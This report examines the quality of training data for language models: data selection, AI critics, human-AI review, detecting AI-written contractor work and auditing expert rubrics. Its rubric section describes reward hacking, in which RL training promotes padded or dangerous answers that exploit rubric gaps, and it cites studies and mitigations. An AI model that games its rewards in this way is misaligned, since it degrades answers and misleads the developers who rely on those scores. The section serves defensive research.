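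Both kinds of score became popular because of the claim that a model trained on a small, well-chosen part of a dataset beats one trained on all of it. Li and colleagues tested this on two datasets, Alpaca (52,002 examples) and WizardLM (about 70,000). AlpacaEval has GPT-4 compare a model's answers with reference answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
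|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 26.5 | 41.7 |
| Selected 5% of Alpaca | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| All of WizardLM | 62.0 | 37.8 |
| Selected 10% of WizardLM | 61.4 | 33.1 |

Models trained on the selected sets did as well or better when GPT-4 compared answers, but both scored about five points lower on the knowledge test. This is consistent with selection improving the form of the answers more than their content. The evidence is mixed, though, because scores on ARC, a set of science questions, rose by 11 points for Alpaca and barely changed for WizardLM.

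Any bias GPT-4 has toward its own style can't fully explain its judgments, because people also preferred the model trained on selected Alpaca data. Three people compared answers to 100 instructions and preferred that model on 49 and the other on 26, with the rest tied. For WizardLM, the split was 37 to 31, which could easily be chance.

If a subset selected by a score beats the full dataset, the score may not be the reason, because a random subset might beat it too. *InstructDiff* (2026) included a random subset in its comparison, with each subset a tenth of the data. Superfilter calculates instruction-following difficulty with a small model, and InstructDiff's own method uses the entropy, or uncertainty, of a model's predictions. The two columns use different scales.

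| Training data | Mathematics | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 27.16 | 7.34 |
| Random tenth | 27.94 | 7.20 |
| Superfilter's tenth | 27.51 | 6.61 |
| InstructDiff's tenth | 29.80 | 8.01 |

In mathematics, training on a random tenth of the demonstrations beat training on the full set. Superfilter's selection also beat the full set, but it did slightly worse than the random tenth. On general instructions, Superfilter did worse than both the random tenth and the full set. InstructDiff's own method did best, but a new method usually does best in the paper that introduces it.

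*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested selection methods on pools of up to six million examples, and all but two did not improve as the pool grew. It also cites a 2024 finding that common selection methods do worse than random selection when the compute used to run them counts against the training budget.

The evidence for selection is better in coding. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on three sets of records from real projects. Random records brought no improvement, records chosen by a trained critic did better, and records whose code had survived in the project did best. The model trained on the surviving code solved 50.4% of benchmark tasks, compared with about 46% for random records. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, most of the gain remained when the selected records were matched for length, so the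 selection score measured more than length.

So selection can help, but instruction-following difficulty is not a reliable criterion. A developer should compare any selected set with a random one of the same size, using tests with known correct answers as well as an LLM judge. The original claim is also less relevant to a buyer of expert work. Alpaca and WizardLM consist largely of answers that language models wrote, so discarding most of them wastes little money. Someone who has paid for 100,000 expert tasks saves only computing time by training on 10,000 of them, and may drop the only example of a rare drug interaction.

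### AI critics

An AI critic lists possible faults in a demonstration, each tied to a passage, and a person decides which are real. A listed fault is easier to check than a grade, because a reviewer can look up whether an antibiotic interacts with warfarin but has no way to verify a score of 3 out of 5.

In one of two early OpenAI studies, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some also saw eight criticisms from a model. Other contributors had deliberately written some of the summaries with a subtle flaw, so the researchers knew what there was to find. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% of the time with it. The contributors who wrote the flawed summaries judged 73% of the criticisms people made without help to be valid, and 71%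 of those made with help.

People made more criticisms when they had help. The share that were invalid hardly changed, so the number of invalid criticisms also rose. Valid criticisms went from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic, CriticGPT, mostly on programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. But it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When reviewers started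 from its list of criticisms and deleted those they thought wrong, the final list was about as complete as the critic's own and had fewer false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues then had the critic read ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contributor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no criticisms rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

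The comparison is encouraging, but it combines two effects, because the critic both selected the answers people reread and showed them what to look for. It may have found worse answers, made reviewers more attentive, or persuaded some of them to give lower ratings. Reviewers found no serious problem in about three-quarters of the flagged answers, and neither percentage measures how many faults the critic missed.

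More recent critics can handle much harder material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists assessed individual review comments on research papers, which are closer to long expert demonstrations than short programs are. The best-rated human reviewer's comments were factually correct 92.3% of the time. The three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower, so about one in six of their comments was wrong, but they raised more significant issues. A developer could use such a critic to find faults, as long as someone competent checks each reported fault before rejecting the work.

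### Whether people with AI help do better than either alone

A reviewer with an AI critic should at least outperform a reviewer without one. Outperforming the AI alone is much harder, and if the pair can't do that, the developer is paying for human review that doesn't improve the result and may make it worse.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People answered first without help, then again after questioning GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. People moved toward the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less strongly than when it was right. When they first read its arguments for both answers, they were more accurate in cases where the model was wrong,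 but not significantly more accurate overall.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result fits a wider pattern. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both only where people alone were more accurate than the AI.

Jain and colleagues got a better result by giving people only the items on which the AI was unsure. Their AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers, 50 times each. Its confidence in a verdict was the share of runs that agreed. If confidence was 62% or lower, a majority vote of people replaced the AI's verdict.

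| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the vote 71.3%, even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. The last row probably overstates the benefit of showing people the evidence, because those votes came from a later round, when some of the same people had had more practice. In a further round, practised people without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

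Accuracy also depended on what people were shown. When the AI was right about an uncertain sentence, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct about 85% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than people without help. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. In the final round, showing practised people the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning made them less accurate overall.

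The two studies are compatible because they gave people different roles. In the Recchia experiment, people worked on every question with a model that knew more than they did, while in the Google DeepMind study they decided only the cases they could judge better than the model. Both studies used online participants judging single facts or short questions, so neither shows how well a senior lawyer would review a forty-page memo. A specialist is more likely than those participants to know something the critic doesn't, which favours combining specialist and critic, but that advantage will shrink as models improve.

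A developer can limit the harm by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the critic's list. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The list should show the disputed passage and the evidence, but not the critic's overall grade.

### Replacing weak demonstrations

Finding a bad demonstration still leaves the problem of what to put in its place. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, have a model write a replacement and a person choose between the two. The usual pipeline spends such comparisons on DPO, whereas iterative label refinement spends them on improving the demonstrations:

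1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it was not trained on, so that it can't simply repeat the mistakes it memorised.
3. Show a person the original demonstration and the new answer, and ask which is better.
4. Replace the original where the new answer wins, changing at most 15% of the dataset and starting with the most confident choices.
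5. Fine-tune a fresh model on the revised data, and repeat.

This can work because a model trained on flawed demonstrations often makes fewer mistakes than the demonstrations contain. Ye and colleagues confirmed this on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests (SaferPaca). To imitate unreliable contributors, they had small models write the demonstrations and make the comparisons, then trained larger models on them.

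In all four combinations of task and model size, fine-tuning followed by DPO was little or no better than fine-tuning alone, and sometimes worse. Refinement did better every time, although the gains were only a few percentage points. Ye and colleagues explain that DPO has to keep the model close to its starting point so that it doesn't learn the errors in the comparisons, but this also keeps it from unlearning the errors in the demonstrations. Refinement avoids this problem by training a fresh model in each round. When both demonstrations and comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary. Replacing demonstrations without using any comparisons made the model worse.

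In a repeat of the test, people had only one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement again beat DPO over two rounds. One contributor had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another person replaced that with a correct answer from the model. But the hurried demonstrations were shorter than typical GPT-4 answers, and GPT-4o judged the finished models, so a preference for longer answers may account for part of the gain.

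Ye and colleagues say the data improves as long as people choose the better answer more than half the time. That holds if the model writes about as well as the contributors, but expert work needs much more accurate comparisons. The table shows the share of correct demonstrations after one round, assuming that each answer is either right or wrong, the model's mistakes are independent of the contributor's, and replacements are unlimited.

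| How often people pick the right answer when only one is right | Contributors 60% right, model 65% right | Contributors 90% right, model 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 80% |
| 70% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 81% | 94% |

Choosing between a contributor's demonstration and a model's answer improves the data slightly even when the choice is random, if the contributors are weak. If they are good, reviewers must choose correctly about 80% of the time to avoid making the data worse. Only someone who knows the pharmacology should therefore compare a pharmacist's demonstration with a model's answer. A reviewer without that knowledge may well replace a blunt, correct warning about bleeding with a smoother answer that omits the risk.

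## Detecting AI-written and dishonest work

A contributor who pastes the warfarin question into a chatbot gets back a fluent answer that is probably right about the bleeding. The answer will pass format and source checks, and an LLM judge may prefer it to what the pharmacist would have written. The developer can't tell from content checks who wrote the answer, so they need evidence of how the contributor produced it.

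In one experiment, a content check would have scored AI-written work higher than human work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, paid people to summarise medical abstracts and measured the share of essential keywords each summary kept. Summaries that a classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the keywords, compared with 31% for those it labelled as human.

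Even if AI-written work scores higher, accepting it wastes money. The 100,000 expert tasks in the earlier example cost $60 million to produce, so if a tenth of them are AI-written, the developer has paid $6 million for text it could have generated for very little. The AI-written tasks also add little new knowledge, because a developer hires a pharmacist for the questions that models get wrong, and another model will probably get many of them wrong too.

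The errors also stop being independent. If 20 contributors consult the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes and agree with one another, so a majority vote or Dawid and Skene's method will treat them as reliable.

People in the industry also often cite model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on other models' output. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays New Scientist interviews, quotes Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham. He thinks collapse is probably not happening in practice, because even 10% human data prevents it. The wasted money and the shared errors are better reasons to look for AI-written work.

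Some uses of AI do much less harm. One contributor in the same article first had a chatbot check her work against the guidelines, and only later had it write whole scenarios. The developer should say in advance which uses it forbids, because otherwise an honest contributor can break a rule without knowing it.

### How common it is

The best-known early estimate of how much crowd work is AI-written comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts, and collected 46 different summaries. They then trained a classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote for the same task. The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-written at a 50% probability threshold,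 and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold.

The sample was very small, and even the lower estimate has a 95% interval from 20% to 45%. The task was also tempting to cheat on, because summarising an abstract is tedious and a chatbot can do it easily. When Veselovsky and colleagues repeated the task a few weeks later with 168 people on the recruitment site Prolific, they estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written.

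Newer figures on AI use among Prolific workers seem to conflict. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants admit to using language models on open-ended questions. But *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that few submissions involve AI help, that a small number of workers account for much of it, and that researchers routinely approve AI-assisted work. The study surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and linked the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people to 712,930 of their submissions.

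Both can be right, because one figure is a share of people and the other is a share of submissions. If 34% of workers used AI for one submission in 20, fewer than 2% of submissions would be affected. The linked histories are the stronger evidence, since they record what people did rather than what they admit. They may still understate the problem, because someone with a lot to hide is less likely to donate a chat history, and a ChatGPT history can't reveal the use of other chatbots. They could also overstate it, because all 408 used ChatGPT weekly and so probably relied on it more than the average worker.

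No comparable measurement seems to exist for specialists who write training data, and the Prolific results may not carry over to them. A chatbot saves a lawyer far more time on a six-hour memo than it saves someone on a ten-minute survey, but the lawyer also has a better-paid job to lose. The available evidence comes from contributors' own estimates. One told New Scientist that using AI was very widespread and that every company she had worked for tried to catch it.

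### Records of how people worked

Data companies screen applicants before the work begins. Bianet describes a video interview in which an AI avatar assesses both the content of an applicant's answers and their speech, including pace and filler words. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the screening is accurate, and rejected applicants with doctorates told each other online that they could see no pattern in the decisions. Even a perfect check of a pharmacist's identity and credentials wouldn't show that she wrote her answer herself.

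**Time on task.** If someone submits a long answer faster than anyone could type it, they did not write it. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. Checking speed is useful even when the cause is uncertain, because impossibly fast answers are usually poor.

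Behavioral checks miss most AI use, though. In a second Prolific experiment, with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues flagged anyone who finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page. These rules flagged 31 people, of whom 11 later admitted using AI. Another 31 people who had not been flagged also admitted it. The rules caught only about a quarter of the 42 people who admitted using AI, and some of the 20 flagged people who denied it were probably lying.

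**Typing and pasting.** A web page can record each keystroke and paste. In the first Prolific experiment, the classifier labelled 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had pasted text, and 9% when the worker had not. Pasting alone proves little, since many people paste in quotations or draft in another program, so it helps to check what they pasted. In the Mechanical Turk study, 13 of the summaries with pasted text shared little text with the original abstract, and the classifier labelled 10 of those 13 as AI-written. A lawyer who drafts a memo in a word processor will paste all of it, so for long expert tasks the document's revision history is more informative.

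**Screen monitoring.** Mercor requires contractors to use Insightful, time-tracking software that also monitors what they do on their computers. Data companies say they need such software to record hours and prevent cheating, according to Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One contributor told New Scientist that he had used AI himself and was then promoted to catch others. He described a tool that took screenshots at random times. Some contributors had a chatbot open in another tab, and the names of desktop folders revealed others' AI use.

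No company appears to have published how accurate such monitoring is. It can't record what happens away from the monitored computer. Having a chatbot open is also not always a sign of cheating, because some projects pay people to find questions that a model can't answer.

Monitoring also creates records that someone can steal. Bianet reports that Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits in April 2026, after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and images of contractors' screens. Mercor told TechCrunch it was investigating with outside forensics experts, according to Futurism's *AI Exploitation*. The same month, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included invasive screen monitoring.

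**Similarity between submissions.** A chatbot tends to give different people much the same answer. The summaries that the Prolific classifier labelled as AI-written scored 46% on a similarity measure, compared with 27% for the others. This comparison is somewhat circular, since a classifier that looks for typical chatbot phrasing will pick out texts that resemble each other. A developer can check more directly by generating several chatbot answers to each task and looking for submissions that closely match them. This works poorly when a question has one right answer, because two honest pharmacists will also name the same drug interaction.

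### Text classifiers

A text classifier estimates from the words alone whether a model wrote them. Reported accuracy ranges from poor to perfect. One of the best results comes from Prolific, for an authenticity check it built itself. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes the test, in which chatbots completed 125 surveys and people completed 124.

| Detector | Tested on | Result | Who reported it |
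|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 10 summaries by ChatGPT | Caught 6 | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| OpenAI's detector, as of 2023 | AI-written text | Caught 26% | OpenAI, cited by Veselovsky and colleagues |
| Classifier trained on the same task | Human and ChatGPT summaries it had not seen | 97% to 99% accurate | Veselovsky and colleagues, who built it |
| Prolific's authenticity check | 125 chatbot surveys and 124 human ones | Caught all 125, with no false flags | Prolific, which built it |

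Both good results come from detectors tested by the people who built them. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify Prolific's claims because the company hasn't let outside researchers use the tool, and noted that Prolific has a financial stake in the result. Prolific's test also used surveys that chatbots completed from start to finish, which are easier to detect than a chatbot's answer after a pharmacist has rewritten half of it. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from earlier research that detectors do much worse on paraphrased text, on unfamiliar subjects and on text that a person and a model wrote together.

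Detectors are also weak on short texts. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that existing detectors were designed for long passages, not the short answers people type into survey boxes. One-line reasons for preference labels have the same problem, and a label with no written reason has no text to classify.

The gap between GPTZero and the classifier trained on the same task suggests that a developer would do better to train its own classifier. The developer would need answers known to be written by people, perhaps under supervision, and answers from current chatbots to the same questions. It would also have to repeat the work as chatbots change.

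### How many accusations are false

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 tasks, of which 1,000 are AI-written. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 900 AI-written tasks and 180 honest ones, so one in six of its flags is wrong. It misses the other 100 AI-written tasks.

The share of false accusations depends heavily on how common AI-written work is:

| Tasks that are AI-written | AI-written tasks flagged | Honest tasks flagged | Accusations that are false |
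|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 140 | 5% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 17% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 69% |

If experts use AI as rarely as the linked ChatGPT histories suggest Prolific participants do, most of the work this classifier flags would have been done without AI.

Prolific found no false flags on 124 human surveys, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%. Better evidence comes from about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, of which the tool flagged fewer than 1%. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-flag rate on that kind of survey would be about 1% at most.

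False flags also accumulate. An honest contributor who submits 50 tasks, each with a 2% chance of a false flag, has a 64% chance of at least one. A developer who removed people after a single flag would therefore lose most of its busiest honest contributors. Waiting for five flags in 50 tasks would wrongly put only about 0.3% of honest contributors under suspicion, and would still catch nearly everyone who used AI for ten of the tasks. This threshold works well when a few people submit most of the AI-written work. It works less well if the classifier repeatedly flags an honest person, such as a lawyer whose formal prose resembles a chatbot's.

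Records of how people worked can separate true flags from false ones. Going by the Prolific figures, workers pasted text into about 87% of the AI-written summaries and 36% of the others. At those rates, contributors would have pasted text into about 850 of the 1,080 flagged tasks, and only 64 of those flags would be false. About half of the flags on the other 230 tasks, where nobody pasted anything, would be false. This is only a rough illustration, because it assumes that the classifier's labels on Prolific are correct and that its mistakes are unrelated to pasting.

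The developer can reasonably drop a task that has a five-in-six chance of being AI-written, although dropping all 1,080 would discard more than 1,000 hours of honest expert work. But the same odds don't justify ending someone's income. A short call asking the pharmacist to explain why she recommended paracetamol would be fairer, and would also test her competence.

### Cases at data companies

The most detailed recent account is *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), by the journalist Joseph Cox of 404 Media. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the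 three, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

The internal instructions forbid reviewers to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, chatbot-like punctuation and very fast work, and are supposed to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They may not tell contributors why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This leaves an innocent contributor with no way to answer the accusation. A second reviewer who sees the evidence but not the first verdict would catch some mistakes without revealing the clues to contributors.

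An older case involved Scale AI, which was supposed to staff a programme called Bulba Experts with specialists to train Google's AI systems. Futurism reports that, according to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT.

Cheating doesn't always involve AI. A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes chose the worst one, to sabotage the models. No text classifier would detect this, but hidden questions with known answers would expose someone who did it often.

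### Time limits and the temptation to cheat

Many contributors blame their working conditions. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed at Mercor described projects in which the demands grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. One retail specialist had to write questions that would defeat a model, and her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She then switched off Insightful and asked chatbots for help. Almost Social (2026) quotes a passage in which contributors whose work arrived in the evening swapped tips on staying awake.

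Tight time limits also make time records less reliable. A television writer called Chris told Dzieza that colleagues who reported running over the limit were gone the next day. He began switching off the timer while he read the instructions, and worked unpaid once he reached the limit. His recorded times were too short, so a check for suspiciously fast work could mistake his careful work for rushed work.

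These accounts make it plausible that time pressure lowers quality, but they don't prove it, because they come from people who chose to talk to a journalist, and the retail specialist's task may have become harder for other reasons. Still, the pay clearly gives careful people the most reason to leave, while those who use a chatbot can stay. Someone who needs six hours for a task and gets paid for three and a half earns 58% of the advertised hourly rate.

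Asking people not to use AI only partly prevents it. In the experiment with 720 people, the estimated share of AI-written summaries fell from 28% to 16% when Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked people not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Blocking copy and paste instead worked equally well, but it meant that pasting could no longer be used as a sign of AI use. The direct request also lowered the share of essential keywords in the summaries that people apparently wrote themselves.

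A developer can test the effect of time limits on its own project by randomly giving some contributors eight hours for a task and others three and a half. Reviewers who don't know which limit applied would check the work for errors and signs of AI use, and the developer would then compare the two groups.

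## Checking expert rubrics

A wrong preference label misleads a model about one pair of answers, whereas a rubric scores every answer the model tries on a question, often eight at a time. If four of the eight meet a faulty criterion and four don't, that criterion distorts the 16 comparisons between the two groups, and it does so again whenever training returns to the question. Once the model finds a kind of answer that the rubric overrates, it also writes more of them.

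### A rubric with two faults

Suppose a pharmacist writes this rubric for the warfarin question:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | 4 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 2 |
| Sends the user to her prescriber or pharmacist | 2 |
| Gives a thorough explanation | 2 |

The last criterion is vague because the grader has to decide what counts as thorough, and length is the easiest thing to go by. The rubric also needs a criterion that deducts points for telling the user that occasional ibuprofen is harmless.

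GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, converts each score into a push for or against the answer:

push = (answer's score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A push raises the answer's probability if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. The next table compares the pharmacist's rubric with a repaired version that drops the vague criterion and deducts 5 points for calling occasional use harmless.

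| Answer | Original score | Push | Repaired score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 8 | 0 | 8 | +0.99 |
| Correct, with three paragraphs of padding | 10 | +0.82 | 8 | +0.99 |
| Padded, and adds that a tablet or two on bad days is fine | 10 | +0.82 | 3 | −1.21 |
| States the bleeding risk and stops | 4 | −1.63 | 4 | −0.77 |

Under the original rubric, training promotes the dangerous answer as strongly as the padded correct one and doesn't promote the short correct answer. A more careful grader wouldn't help, because the dangerous answer does state the risk, suggest paracetamol and mention the prescriber.

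In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat the model it started from when strong LLM judges graded with the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without it. The judges without the rubric were also language models with biases of their own, so their verdict is weaker evidence than a comparison by experts would be. The paper explains that if a rubric doesn't cover precision, relevance or concision, a model can meet more of the listed criteria while its answers get worse in those respects. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe such exploitation as overfitting, in which the model learns the quirks of one rubric instead of what the rubric was meant to measure.

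Adding up points also lets an answer miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. In the pharmacist's rubric, an answer that never mentions bleeding but meets the other three criteria earns 6 points, two more than an answer that states only the bleeding risk. One remedy is to group criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

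Developers can also try to limit the damage during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that drops a random subset of criteria at every step, so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice. But dropping criteria can't add a missing one. *RubricArmor* also repairs rubrics before training starts, which requires the developer to know what to test for.

### Criteria that test one thing

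A single-point criterion makes one claim about an answer, which a grader can mark true or false. "States the bleeding risk and suggests paracetamol" makes two claims, so graders may disagree about an answer that states the risk but doesn't suggest paracetamol. To test a criterion, a reviewer tries to write an answer that satisfies only part of it. If she succeeds, the author should split the criterion. The measure is the share of criteria that need splitting.

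Rubric authors can also split criteria too far. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting each criterion to the smallest meaningful unit, because splitting it further can give credit to confidently wrong answers. Suppose an author divides "suggests a painkiller that is safe with warfarin" into "suggests a painkiller" and "the painkiller is safe with warfarin". An answer that recommends naproxen, which raises the risk of bleeding as warfarin does, would then earn half the points. So the reviewer should also check each criterion separately to see whether a harmful answer could earn points from it.

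### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the important requirements for an answer, including things it must avoid, that appear in the rubric. Nobody has a complete list of those requirements, but a second expert can write a rubric for the same question without seeing the first one. The measure is then

coverage = second expert's criteria that the rubric also contains / all of the second expert's criteria

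*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare rubrics written by language models with rubrics written by people. Two criteria matched only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. The models' rubrics contained 26% to 54% of the human criteria, even though some of them had 13 to 15 items and most human rubrics had 4 to 6.

A missing criterion can change which answer a rubric scores higher. One user in the benchmark asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic on an assumed rate, so it gave the higher score to an answer that picked 3%.

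Partial coverage also makes judges less accurate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer in 75.4% of pairs when given two randomly chosen human criteria per question, and in 85.3% when given eight.

Two independent rubrics also give a rough estimate of how many criteria both experts missed. Suppose one expert lists 8 criteria, the other lists 6, and 4 appear in both. The second expert found half of the first one's criteria, so she presumably found about half of everything that matters, which makes the total about 12. Together they listed 10, so about 2 are missing. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate of missing criteria is too low if the experts tend to miss the same things, for instance because they learned from the same guideline.

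The projects differ on whether rubric writers should see model answers first. Zhang and colleagues' annotators worked from the instruction alone, so that no particular answer could bias them. Mehta and colleagues' writers read several model responses, then restated in their own words what the user wanted. Writing blind suits a benchmark that has to be fair to any answer. A training rubric also has to penalise the model's mistakes, and a writer can't foresee all of them. A reasonable compromise is to write the rubric blind, then read about ten of the model's answers and add penalties for their faults. In the warfarin example, this would probably have revealed the advice about a tablet or two on bad days.

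### Telling good answers from bad ones

A criterion is useful for training if good answers meet it more often than bad ones. Educational testing measures this with the discrimination index, which is the share of good answers that meet the criterion minus the share of bad answers that do. If 95% of good answers about warfarin state the bleeding risk and 40% of bad ones do, the index for that criterion is 55 points. If another criterion asks whether the answer is thorough, and graders say yes for 50% of the good answers and 70% of the bad ones, its index is −20 points, which means it favors bad answers over good ones.

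A criterion that every answer meets has an index of zero and has no effect on GRPO. The author can usually delete it, but should keep penalties for rare and serious errors. If only one bad answer in 50 recommends a lethal dose, the index for that penalty will be close to zero in any small test.

The rubric as a whole must also give answers different scores. In one *RubricBench* pair about drinking water, both answers met every criterion, so the judge made up a reason to prefer one. In GRPO, a group of answers with identical scores provides no learning signal. If a model passes a single yes-or-no test 10% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will fail 43% of the time.

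A developer can therefore measure how often the answers in a group get different scores. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a model that rewrites users' questions into search queries. Scores differed in only 6.5% of groups when the model got a yes-or-no reward for finding the right document, compared with about 44% when the reward included an expert rubric.

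Scores need to differ, but the differences can still push the model in the wrong direction. An automatic reward without the rubric produced different scores in 41% of groups, nearly as many as with the rubric. Yet the model trained on that reward put the right document in the top three results 71.94% of the time, while searching with the user's original question did so 71.91% of the time.

### Agreement between graders

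Two graders who apply the same rubric to the same answer should reach the same verdicts. To test this, the developer has them mark a set of answers separately and calculates raw agreement and kappa for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend this in *Autorubric* because a single score for the whole answer would hide which criteria are unreliable.

In one test, two LLM judges marked reports from three AI research assistants on 931 criteria that AI researchers had written. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on about 28% of the verdicts on criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% for criteria about listing things or going into depth. In another test, on university chemistry exams, an LLM judge matched the human graders on 78.0% of decisions, and on 80.7% after it had seen five graded examples. The criteria in that test were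 simple yes-or-no points, so a developer shouldn't assume that a judge will apply a clear rubric correctly.

One rubric rarely provides enough data for this measure. Ten answers give only ten pairs of verdicts per criterion, so the developer has to pool verdicts across similar criteria or across all of one contributor's rubrics.

Graders can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if both mistake length for thoroughness. Mehta and colleagues describe a procedure that catches some of these cases:

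1. The author grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the LLM judge gives the same verdict on the criterion.
2. If the verdicts differ, the author looks for an ambiguity in the wording and revises it.
3. The author edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

One of their criteria prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The rubric's author fixed this by defining alliteration as repeated initial consonants on stressed syllables. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a related test, which deletes the passage that earned the credit and grades the answer again. The answer sometimes still receives the credit. For the warfarin rubric, a reviewer could delete the sentence about bleeding from 20 answers and count how many lose the 4 points.

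### Testing a rubric on ranked answers

A rubric can pass all these tests and still favour the wrong answers, because its weights are off or because the criteria work badly together. The most direct check is to score answers whose order experts have already settled:

1. Experts rank several answers to the question without seeing the rubric.
2. A grader scores the same answers with the rubric, without seeing the ranking.
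3. The developer counts how many pairs the rubric puts in the experts' order.
4. The rubric goes into training only if the count reaches a threshold set in advance.

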